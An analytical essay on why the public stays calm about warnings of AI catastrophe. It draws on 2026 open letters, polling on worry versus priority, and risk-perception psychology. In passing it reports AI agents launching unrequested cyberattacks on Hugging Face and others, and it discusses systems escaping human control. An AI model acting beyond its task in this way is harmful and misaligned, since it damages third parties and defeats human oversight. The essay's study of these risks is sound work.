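# Why the stakes of AI do not register with most people

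## What is the gap, and who says it exists?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Many of the people who build it expect what researchers call transformative AI, which would change society at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Some also think it brings an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the second half of 2026, company leaders, their employees and a British prime minister publicly warned that AI could escape human control.

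Most people tell pollsters that AI worries them, yet few count it among the issues that matter most, and people still pay into pensions and take out thirty-year mortgages. This calm is very strange if the warnings about AI are right. It may be sensible if they are badly exaggerated, but even then it would be odd for so many people to say they are worried and not act on it. Writers on AI risk have been trying to explain the calm for almost twenty years.

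### The claimed stakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next (Zvi Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

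Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. One observer's tally put the share of staff who signed at about 10 per cent at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. We can infer little from this about what the rest believe, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

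In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the companies to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had made cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He also wrote in the essay that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so a reader could reasonably come away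 unsure whether to feel hope or dread.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on a single Saturday. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve AI. Amodei still opposed a pause and wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. By the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

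Politicians have taken up the warning too. In September the sponsors of three American state laws on AI safety wrote to the companies, urging them to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Burnham had just received a letter from the government's AI experts at the AI Security Institute, and he read part of it aloud. The experts were more guarded than he was. They confirmed that companies are using AI to build their next models, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

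In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two years later, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

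The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter of July 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, complained about this at the time. The signatories had written that a good future "is not guaranteed", which Soares thought a very gentle way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. Thezvi defended the vagueness, saying it allowed people with quite different views of the danger to sign. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that some of the public's calm is a reasonable response to the mild warnings it has been given.

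Serious researchers dispute these stakes, some because they expect AI to change society gradually and others because they find the route from today's systems to catastrophe speculative. Karpf (2026) gives a different reason for suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is that Amodei called for slowing the AI race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public.

### Five things that people run together

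The complaint that the public "doesn't get it" can refer to any of five things that a person may lack:

1. having heard of the danger;
2. believing that it is possible, or even likely;
3. feeling afraid of it;
4. ranking it above other issues (survey researchers speak of salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds and how highly they rank it against others);
5. acting on it, by voting, giving money, changing jobs or doing anything else that has a cost.

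Ruth, a hypothetical chemistry teacher at a secondary school in Leeds, heard Burnham's warning on the car radio. If a pollster asked her whether AI could end in disaster for humanity, she would say yes and mean it, and if pressed she might put the chance at one in ten. But she would feel no alarm as she said it. She lies awake worrying about her father, who has started leaving the gas on. If asked for the most important problem facing the country, she would say the health service. Both letters she has written to her MP this year were about a bus route.

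Ruth's answers to the pollster are honest and consistent. But she would count as alarmed in a survey that covered only beliefs, and as indifferent in one that covered only priorities. Her case also shows why a single explanation is unlikely to be enough. She may feel no fear because she cannot picture what would happen, while her inaction could have a different cause, such as not knowing of anything a chemistry teacher could do about it. In that case, frightening her would only make her unhappy.

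People close to the subject often overlook these differences. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the remark that an all-out race looks absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Ruth could state the stakes, but she hasn't internalized them, which could mean that she doesn't feel afraid, that she hasn't changed her priorities, or both.

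### Where the complaint comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, made an early and full version of the complaint in a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The chapter covers every kind of global catastrophe. In it, he went through biases from the psychology of judgement and considered how each would affect someone thinking about the end of the world. People who live on flood plains, for example, tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and people may discount extinction in the same way because nobody remembers one.

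Yudkowsky noticed that people who would never hurt a child could hear about a threat to the whole species and reply that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive. The same people would be outraged by a proposal to wipe out Britain, and even more horrified if a doctor told them that their child had cancer, although human extinction would kill their child and everyone in Britain. He argued that people respond to descriptions of events and seldom work out what those descriptions include. They know the phrase "end of the world" from myths and films, so they think about it in what he called a "separate magisterium", a realm with its own rules, where deaths stop being bad and a sad ending is a matter of taste. In his view, people have ordinary moral judgement but fail to apply it to human extinction.

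Yudkowsky had a second answer for those who asked why, if the danger was real, more people weren't doing something about it. The psychologists Latané and Darley ran an experiment in which they let smoke into a room under a door. Of the people who sat there alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three people sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of cases, and when the subject sat with two actors who ignored it, the figure was 10 per cent. People look to see whether the others are worried, while trying to seem calm themselves. Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why more isn't being done about AI are doing the same thing. The suggestion is clever, but he offered it only as one possible part of the explanation, and strangers sharing a room for a few minutes are in a very different situation from a public that has years to read and argue.

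Yudkowsky called his remarks on the separate magisterium anecdotal and regretted that there were no experiments yet on the psychology of existential risk. He also admitted that AI had once given him "not the least anxiety", because he expected such large benefits from it. He warned readers against using the chapter to attack opponents, since almost any uncomfortable idea can be made to look like somebody's bias. He said critics should first show that an opponent has the facts wrong, and only then speculate about the opponent's mind, but later writers have not always followed that advice.

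Eight years later the complaint reached a much larger audience through a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). Harris argued that only three assumptions lead to machines more intelligent than people: intelligence is information processing, we will keep improving our machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Such machines could harm us without hating us, he said, just as builders destroy an anthill that is in their way without hating ants. Most of the talk argues for taking the danger seriously, but it begins with how the audience responds to that danger. Harris told his listeners that they would not find it interesting to be persuaded that their grandchildren would starve in a global famine, but that death by science fiction is fun.

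For Harris the missing thing was emotion, and he included himself: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk." He had heard of the danger, believed in it, ranked it high and acted on it by speaking to a large audience, all without feeling the fear. So the five items in the list above do not have to happen in order, and someone who wants the public to act does not necessarily have to frighten it first. Davey (2016) lost this point in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Davey reported that "most people" seem unable to find the right emotional response, whereas Harris had said "we".

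His other illustration came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an alien civilisation told us to get ready for its arrival in fifty years, the argument goes, we would surely feel more urgency than we do about AI. Some of any such difference may be reasonable, because the aliens would have announced that they were coming, while no one can be as sure when superintelligent AI will arrive or what it will be like.

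Campaigners have since produced longer lists of what goes wrong. PauseAI, which wants governments to pause development of the most powerful AI, has published the fullest one in a guide for its supporters. *The difficult psychology of existential risk* groups the problems into four: people find the subject awkward to raise and hard to believe, understand or act on. Politicians and professionals keep quiet because they expect ridicule. Listeners assume that life will go on as normal, much as about a thousand office workers in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 shut down their computers and finished other small tasks before leaving. Those who do accept the argument often feel powerless, and most end up "carrying on with their days as if they have learned nothing".

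The guide's most persuasive example is Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, who took years to accept the warnings. He later said of the danger, "I didn't want to think too much about it". He attributed this to the difficulty of accepting that one's life's work might be dangerous. That explains a researcher's reluctance better than Ruth's, since she hasn't built a career in AI.

PauseAI is less convincing on people who simply disagree. It assumes that AI is dangerous and then explains disbelief as a search for comfort, which Yudkowsky had warned against doing. It does concede that everyone who has predicted the end of the world so far has been wrong, and it asks supporters to be patient with people who remember this. It also rejects the theory that companies talk up the danger to attract money, partly because the companies said almost nothing about it until May 2023. In 2026 the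 companies are among the loudest voices on the danger, so their earlier silence is no longer a good answer to sceptics who suspect their motives.

Amodei's version of the complaint is that political institutions move too slowly, and the public's feelings hardly matter in it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compares these institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits try to rouse while an army cuts down his forest. Treebeard is wise, but he needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A government could share all of Harris's fear and still act too late.

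## How worried are people about AI, and how much does it matter to them?

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that only 5 per cent of Americans had heard nothing at all about AI by the summer of 2026. Not having heard of AI therefore explains very little of the public's calm. People's beliefs about AI, their worry and the priority they give it are harder to measure, because the results depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Roughly three-quarters of Americans express concern when asked about the danger, but only about one in fifty brings AI up unprompted.

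### What people say when the subject is AI

Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked about the danger most directly. In late September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slowdown, they asked 1,202 adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned, 38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat. Only 11 per cent were not concerned at all.

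That is a lot of people, but the question is easy to say yes to. Ruth, who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, would say she was concerned and then go back to worrying about her father's gas cooker. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say the same, since even a small chance of extinction is worrying. The 73 per cent take the possibility seriously, but far fewer expect it to happen.

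Many of them may also have a different danger in mind than the companies do. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fear of misuse is reasonable, since misuse could also kill a great many people. But the warnings of 2026 were mostly about systems that escape human control, and people who mainly fear misuse have not fully taken in that message.

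Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Much of the public therefore shares these leaders' worry about AI but does not trust them. Distrust could add to the worry if people think that reckless people are in charge. It could also lead them to dismiss any particular warning from these leaders as salesmanship.

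Large majorities support rules for AI. In the same poll, 91 per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac also offered four options on pace; 47 per cent chose slowing down, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The 30 per cent favour a stricter policy than Amodei, who opposes a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers another September poll, also reported that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

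AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too quick. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

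Other pollsters got somewhat different figures on speed. The Economist and YouGov found 71 per cent saying "too quickly" in May (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). Blue Rose Research, a political research firm, reports only 57 per cent saying "too fast" in its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, but it let people answer "not sure" and 15 per cent did. Without them, the figure rises to 67 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for AP-NORC on the same basis. So about two-thirds of Americans with a view think AI is moving too fast, and this is one of the firmer findings on the subject.

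In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on medical research over ten years and only 16 per cent a bad one, so the worry about AI is not a general dislike of technology. People are far gloomier about AI becoming more intelligent than humans. When Blue Rose Research asked about this, 69 per cent said it would be mostly harmful and 17 per cent said mostly beneficial.

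Views also vary with use. In the summer survey, 54 per cent of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, and 9 per cent expected it to be positive. Heavy users, who see the most of what AI can do, were less pessimistic and split evenly, at 29 per cent each way. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it.

### What people say when the subject is everything

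In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 1,793 adults to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about (*American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey*, 2026). Economic issues were named by 27 per cent, immigration by 7 per cent, and technology or AI by 2 per cent, which is about 36 people. Another 27 per cent gave no answer or didn't know.

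*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists the answers that at least 4 per cent of registered voters gave. The list includes healthcare, foreign policy and Trump, but not AI.

However, people evidently care about issues that they do not think of in the few seconds they give to an open-ended survey question. When Pew asked another 1,761 people the same question but gave them five issues to choose from, 19 per cent chose healthcare, compared with 4 per cent in the open-ended version. For education, the shares were 5 per cent and 1 per cent. Pew did not include AI among the five issues, so its survey cannot show how much listing AI would have raised its share.

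AP-NORC did offer AI as an option, and it let people count as many issues as they liked among the most important for their vote. In its poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 per cent included AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is far more than 2 per cent, and a campaigner could fairly quote it as proof that millions of voters care. But the economy got 85 per cent, the cost of living 84, healthcare 69 and the war with Iran 64. The five figures add up to 337 per cent, so the average person included more than three of these issues, and AI was the one most often left out.

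At the other extreme, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts in May which single issue should be Congress's top priority. Only 1 per cent chose AI, but only 2 per cent chose the war with Iran, which the United States was fighting at the time. By October, about seven in ten voters wanted ending that war to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, according to Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). People can care a good deal about something and still not put it first, so a tiny share on a question that allows only one answer is weak evidence that they don't care.

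Ranking AI against many other issues avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how many answers each person may give. Blue Rose Research placed AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, even though most people say AI might threaten human survival. It also found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, though from a low start.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, are the part of AI that does stir voters. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the leading issues in Gallup's October survey of registered voters. In the same survey, according to EconoTimes, 30 per cent called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 per cent for Iran. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent said they would oppose an AI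 data centre in their community. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* that 61 per cent of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8 per cent like them for it.

EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". This seems right, but people who oppose data centres have not necessarily grasped the stakes of AI. They may be worried about their electricity bills and never have thought about extinction.

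### Do believers rank AI higher?

The figures so far on worry and on priorities come from different polls of different people. People who fear extinction may rank AI near the top of their priorities, while a large unworried majority lowers its average ranking. To find out, we need both answers from the same people.

The Argument, an American online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. The share who said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues was 25 per cent.

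Out of every 100 voters polled, 27 think extinction is likely. Of those 27, 25 do not rank AI highly, which leaves two who do. Six of the 100 rank AI highly, so the other four must be among the 73 who do not think extinction is likely.

| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not think it likely, or are unsure | 4 | 69 | 73 |
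| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 per cent of voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity treat it as a top issue (two in 27), compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of those who don't (four in 73) and 6 per cent of all voters. On these figures, voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue.

But the figure of two believers comes from subtracting one rounded number from another, and rounding matters a lot when the difference is so small. The 27 could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and the 25 anything from 24.5 to 25.5, so the true difference could be anywhere between one and three voters in 100. That would put the share of believers who rank AI highly between about 4 and 11 per cent. Believers would be two or three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly at the top of that range, but less likely at the bottom. We therefore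 can't tell from the poll whether the belief has no effect on priorities or a modest one.

Most of the minority of people who expect AI to end humanity are not treating it as an emergency. Even on the most favourable assumption about rounding, nearly nine in ten of them put two other issues above it.

Most of the few voters who rank AI highly, about four of the six in the table, probably do not expect extinction. They may care about jobs, children or data centres. A politician who set out to please the voters most interested in AI might spend very little time on the danger that Amodei and Burnham described.

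Jain's headline, that these believers "don't care", is too strong. They could choose only two issues, in a year when most voters were worried about prices, and AI may have come third. Still, it is hard to see how the cost of living could matter more than everyone's survival. Either these voters don't use "likely" in its usual sense, or the belief doesn't affect them the way a belief about death normally does. Jain leans towards the second explanation and thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Before accepting that, we should ask how reliable the answers are.

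### How much weight the answers can bear

Small changes in wording can change poll results a lot. When Blue Rose Research asked about optimism in two ways, 18 per cent of respondents were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44 per cent were optimistic about the future development of AI. Someone could argue that Americans welcome AI, or that they don't, by choosing which result to cite.

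But the share of pessimists hardly changed, at 39 per cent with one wording and 41 with the other. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 39 per cent expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, while 35 per cent chose a middle option. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good in daily life, and 53 per cent chose harm. About four in ten Americans seem to be pessimistic more or less however the question is asked, and many others seem to lean one way or the other if pressed.

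The gap between good and bad expectations is just as sensitive to how a poll is done. Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, by a margin of 19 points. In *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), voters polled in April thought AI hurt people's daily lives more than it helped, but by only 5 points. Quinnipiac got nearly the same result in March as in September, so opinion did not swing between the two polls. The difference must come mostly from the wording, the answers offered or who was polled.

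Some critics suspect that people have no real opinions about AI and make them up when a pollster calls. They are partly right. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 adults, described the public's knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". The institute is a campaign group that wants public support, so it has no obvious motive to understate what people know.

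The best test of whether people make up their answers is to ask the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with more than 1,200 people, about four months apart, and measured the correlation between their answers, which is 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second and 1 if they predict them perfectly. For the expected effect of AI on the country, the correlation was 0.64. It would have been near 0 if people had simply invented their answers. For how often people had used AI in the past month, it was 0.66, so opinions about AI in general are about as steady as people's reports of using it. Opinions about extinction could well be less steady, since hardly anyone has to think about it from month to month.

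Agreement bias is a more serious worry. People tend to go along with whatever a question suggests, especially if they haven't thought about it and agreeing has no consequences for them. Blue Rose Research's deck contains what looks like a clear example. In March 2026, 56 per cent said they were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 per cent were concerned about such a job loss from any cause. The first figure should not be higher than the second, because anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. Naming AI in the question seems to have produced some extra worry on the spot.

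If the same thing happened with extinction, The Argument's 27 per cent is too high. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the 27 believers did not mean it and none of those ranked AI among their top issues. The two believers who did rank it there would then be two out of about 13 sincere believers, or 15 per cent instead of 7. Sincere belief would affect priorities more than the raw figures suggest, although most sincere believers would still rank other issues higher.

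The word "likely" also means different things to different voters, from nine chances in ten to "I wouldn't be surprised". If the pollster doesn't fix a date, one voter may be thinking of 2035 and another of the year 3000, and the second has much more reason to put grocery prices first. Ruth's one in ten would probably not count as "likely", so she would be among the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll and outside the 27 per cent in The Argument's. Adding or subtracting these two figures would not give a meaningful number.

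Nearly all the measures of priority are about elections, so AI's low rank as a voting issue may partly reflect the choice of candidates. A voter who was terrified of AI but saw no difference between the candidates on it would be right to choose between them on healthcare. Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on twelve subjects, and on AI 51 per cent said neither. The next highest figure was 33 per cent, for the budget deficit. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 per cent put more trust in the Democrats and 21 per cent in the Republicans. I would not give this explanation too much weight, since Pew asked an open-ended question about what people wanted candidates to discuss, and a frightened voter might be expected to name AI even if the candidates were not yet talking about it.

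All of these respondents were also Americans in an unusually bad year. Kiley and colleagues found that 77 per cent were dissatisfied with the state of the nation, and people had a war and rising prices to worry about as well as AI. People in that mood may tell pollsters they are concerned about almost anything, which would inflate the reported worry about AI, while the war and rising prices push AI down their list of priorities. Both effects would make the gap between worry and priority look wider than in a calmer country, and the American figures are a poor guide to what Ruth's neighbours in Leeds would say.

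## Why does a danger people believe in often fail to frighten them?

Ruth thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will end in disaster for humanity, but this doesn't frighten her. She thinks her father is much less likely to set his kitchen on fire this winter, yet that worry keeps her awake. Psychologists who study risk explain such mismatches by noting that people judge danger by feeling as well as by reasoning, and a fact may change their reasoning without changing how they feel.

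### Reasoning and feeling

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argued in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that people reason about risk, but that danger also produces feelings directly, much as a sudden noise makes people jump before they know what made it. Most earlier theories of choice left out the fear people feel while deciding, and assumed that they combine how bad each outcome would be with how likely it is. When feeling and reasoning conflict, the researchers argued, people often follow the feeling. People with a phobia, for example, are afraid even though they usually know they have little to fear.

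Antonio Damasio and other brain researchers designed a card game that comes close to showing what happens when someone knows about a danger without fearing it. Players drew from four decks, two that paid $100 a card and two that paid $50, but the $100 decks also held occasional losses big enough to outweigh their winnings over time. Later in the game, healthy players' skin showed signs of stress just before they reached for a dangerous deck. Patients with damage to the front of the brain understood the game and wanted to win, but they showed no such signs, returned to the dangerous decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues treat this evidence cautiously because the brain damage may have affected more than fear. They also point out that the patients would have beaten the healthy players if the frightening decks had been the profitable ones.

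Fear depends heavily on how easily people can picture the outcome. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people offered more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from all causes, terrorism included. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are also much more likely to insure against the next one than people without that experience, even when both groups think it equally probable.

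Fear also rises as a danger gets closer in time. When an experimenter told people to expect a strong electric shock, those who had to wait twelve minutes had slower heart rates than those who had to wait three or six. In another study, students could earn $1 by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the moment came, the task was the same, but six of the nine backed out. None of the 49 changed their minds.

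A stated probability has little effect on fear. In several experiments, people sat through a countdown to a possible shock, knowing how strong it would be and how likely. Their hearts raced more when the shock was going to be stronger, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues also report a study in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. People would pay $1 when the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, roughly in line with the expected loss. To avoid a brief, painful shock, they would pay $7 at 1 per cent and $10 at 99 per cent.

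So an argument that raised Ruth's estimate from one in ten to one in five would probably leave her as calm as before. The same research implies that a chance of one in a thousand could terrify her if she had a clear enough picture of what would happen. She can picture her father asleep in his chair and the smell of gas. For "losing control of AI", she has only robots in films, which she knows are made up. Even Amodei's fairly specific warning, about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, describes an event that most people could not see happening.

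Loewenstein and colleagues also offer an evolutionary explanation. People learn very quickly to fear snakes and heights, but react with little fear to guns, cars and hamburgers, which kill far more of them. The researchers found it "tempting" to explain public calm about global warming in the same way, and the explanation is just as tempting for AI. But their firmest evidence comes from people waiting a few minutes for a painful electric shock, and applying it to the extinction of humanity over years is a large extrapolation.

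According to Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has studied risk since the 1970s, most things people think about come with a quick sense of good or bad, which psychologists call affect. People often use this feeling to judge how dangerous something is, a shortcut that *Risk Perception and Affect* calls "the affect heuristic". Slovic and his colleagues noticed its influence in how people rate risks and benefits. Risky activities tend to be useful, because people wouldn't put up with the risk otherwise. Yet people think of useful activities as less risky, because whatever they like seems both useful and safe.

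Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may therefore judge AI to be safer, although the researchers who worry most do so precisely because AI is becoming so capable. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The affect heuristic would predict this of people who have chosen to spend their careers on AI, but we would also expect it if the experts know more and the public worries too much. Either way, the result counts against the idea that people are calm about AI because they don't understand it, since the experts in this study were the calmer group.

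### Learning about a danger from a safe record

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read about a risk with people who discovered it for themselves. The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa several choices between two gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

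The students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among those who had read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned by clicking. They also chose between winning 3 points for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of winning 4, with nothing if they lost. This time 36 per cent of the readers gambled, compared with 88 per cent of the clickers. People who read about a rare outcome gave it more weight than its odds deserved, while people who learned from experience gave it less.

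Part of the reason is that the students stopped early, typically after about seven clicks on each button. Someone who clicks seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Across all the problems, 78 per cent of the students who clicked saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling errors account for the difference between the groups, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, looked for an effect beyond them. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because nobody has experienced human extinction, and nobody could experience it and then make a wiser choice.

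In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber used this research to explain why global warming did not scare people. Most of them knew about it only from statistics, which appeal to reasoning, while their own experience was of ordinary weather. Climate scientists were better trained to rely on statistics, and some had also watched the ice change in the Arctic. Weber thought people take precautions because they worry, so she expected them to take too few until the damage was obvious, when it might be too late. She also expected concern to be unstable, because people who learn from experience give recent events extra weight. They would therefore worry too little about a rare disaster before it happened and too much just afterwards.

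Her account needs one correction. Dialogue Earth reports that the environmental scientist Karen Akerlof later found that many people believed they were already experiencing global warming, not only in single storms but also in changing seasons and lake levels. Whether people experience a warm winter as a sign of danger depends partly on what they believe about it. The same could happen with AI if people began to see events such as the attack on Hugging Face as early cases of the danger the companies warn about.

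Experience does not always mislead. Weber gives the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Some parents read that number and refuse the vaccine. Doctors know the same number but also remember thousands of children who were fine, and they give better advice by recommending it.

Most people know AI as a helpful tool. Ruth uses a chatbot to write practice questions for her chemistry classes. In two years she has had perhaps five hundred conversations with it, and the worst result was a wrong boiling point. Those conversations are good evidence that the chatbot is safe for this use, but much weaker evidence that a future system able to run for weeks and build its own successor would be safe. They still count for something, because anyone who expected disaster from the models of 2024 was wrong, and it is reasonable for people to remember that.

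It is not clear that using AI makes people calmer about it. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that people who were comfortable with technology saw less risk in generative AI (AI that produces text, images or video), while unfamiliarity was associated with more fear. The Annenberg surveys found a similar difference between heavy users and people who had not used AI in the past month. But if using AI made people calmer, opinion should have improved as more people took it up. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025.

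A safe record also affects what people believe. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes are easy to recall, so people overestimate how common they are. Real disasters caused by AI are harder to recall, so people may put the chance of one too low. But this can't fully explain Ruth, who already puts the chance at one in ten, or the 27 per cent of voters who told The Argument's pollsters that extinction from AI was likely.

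### A theory that predicts more fear

One of the best-known findings in the field suggests that AI ought to frighten people badly. In 1987 Slovic published a map of 81 hazards (reproduced by Weber), based on people's ratings of 15 characteristics, such as how new each hazard was and whether those exposed could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic combined them into two scales. Hazards score high on dread if they seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, as nerve gas and nuclear fallout do. They score high on unknown risk if they are new, hard to detect or slow to do harm; genetic engineering was an example at the time. Researchers have used this approach, which psychologists call the psychometric model, ever since to explain why people fear some technologies more than the death toll seems to justify.

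Nuclear power is the standard example of a dreaded technology. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment in which people designed a low-carbon power supply for 2050. The researchers concluded that the public would accept a lot more nuclear power if dread disappeared. According to *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, people feel very threatened by hazards that score high on both of Slovic's scales. AI seems to fit that corner of his map as well as any hazard does, since it is new, even its makers struggle to explain what it does, and many of them say it could escape control and kill everyone.

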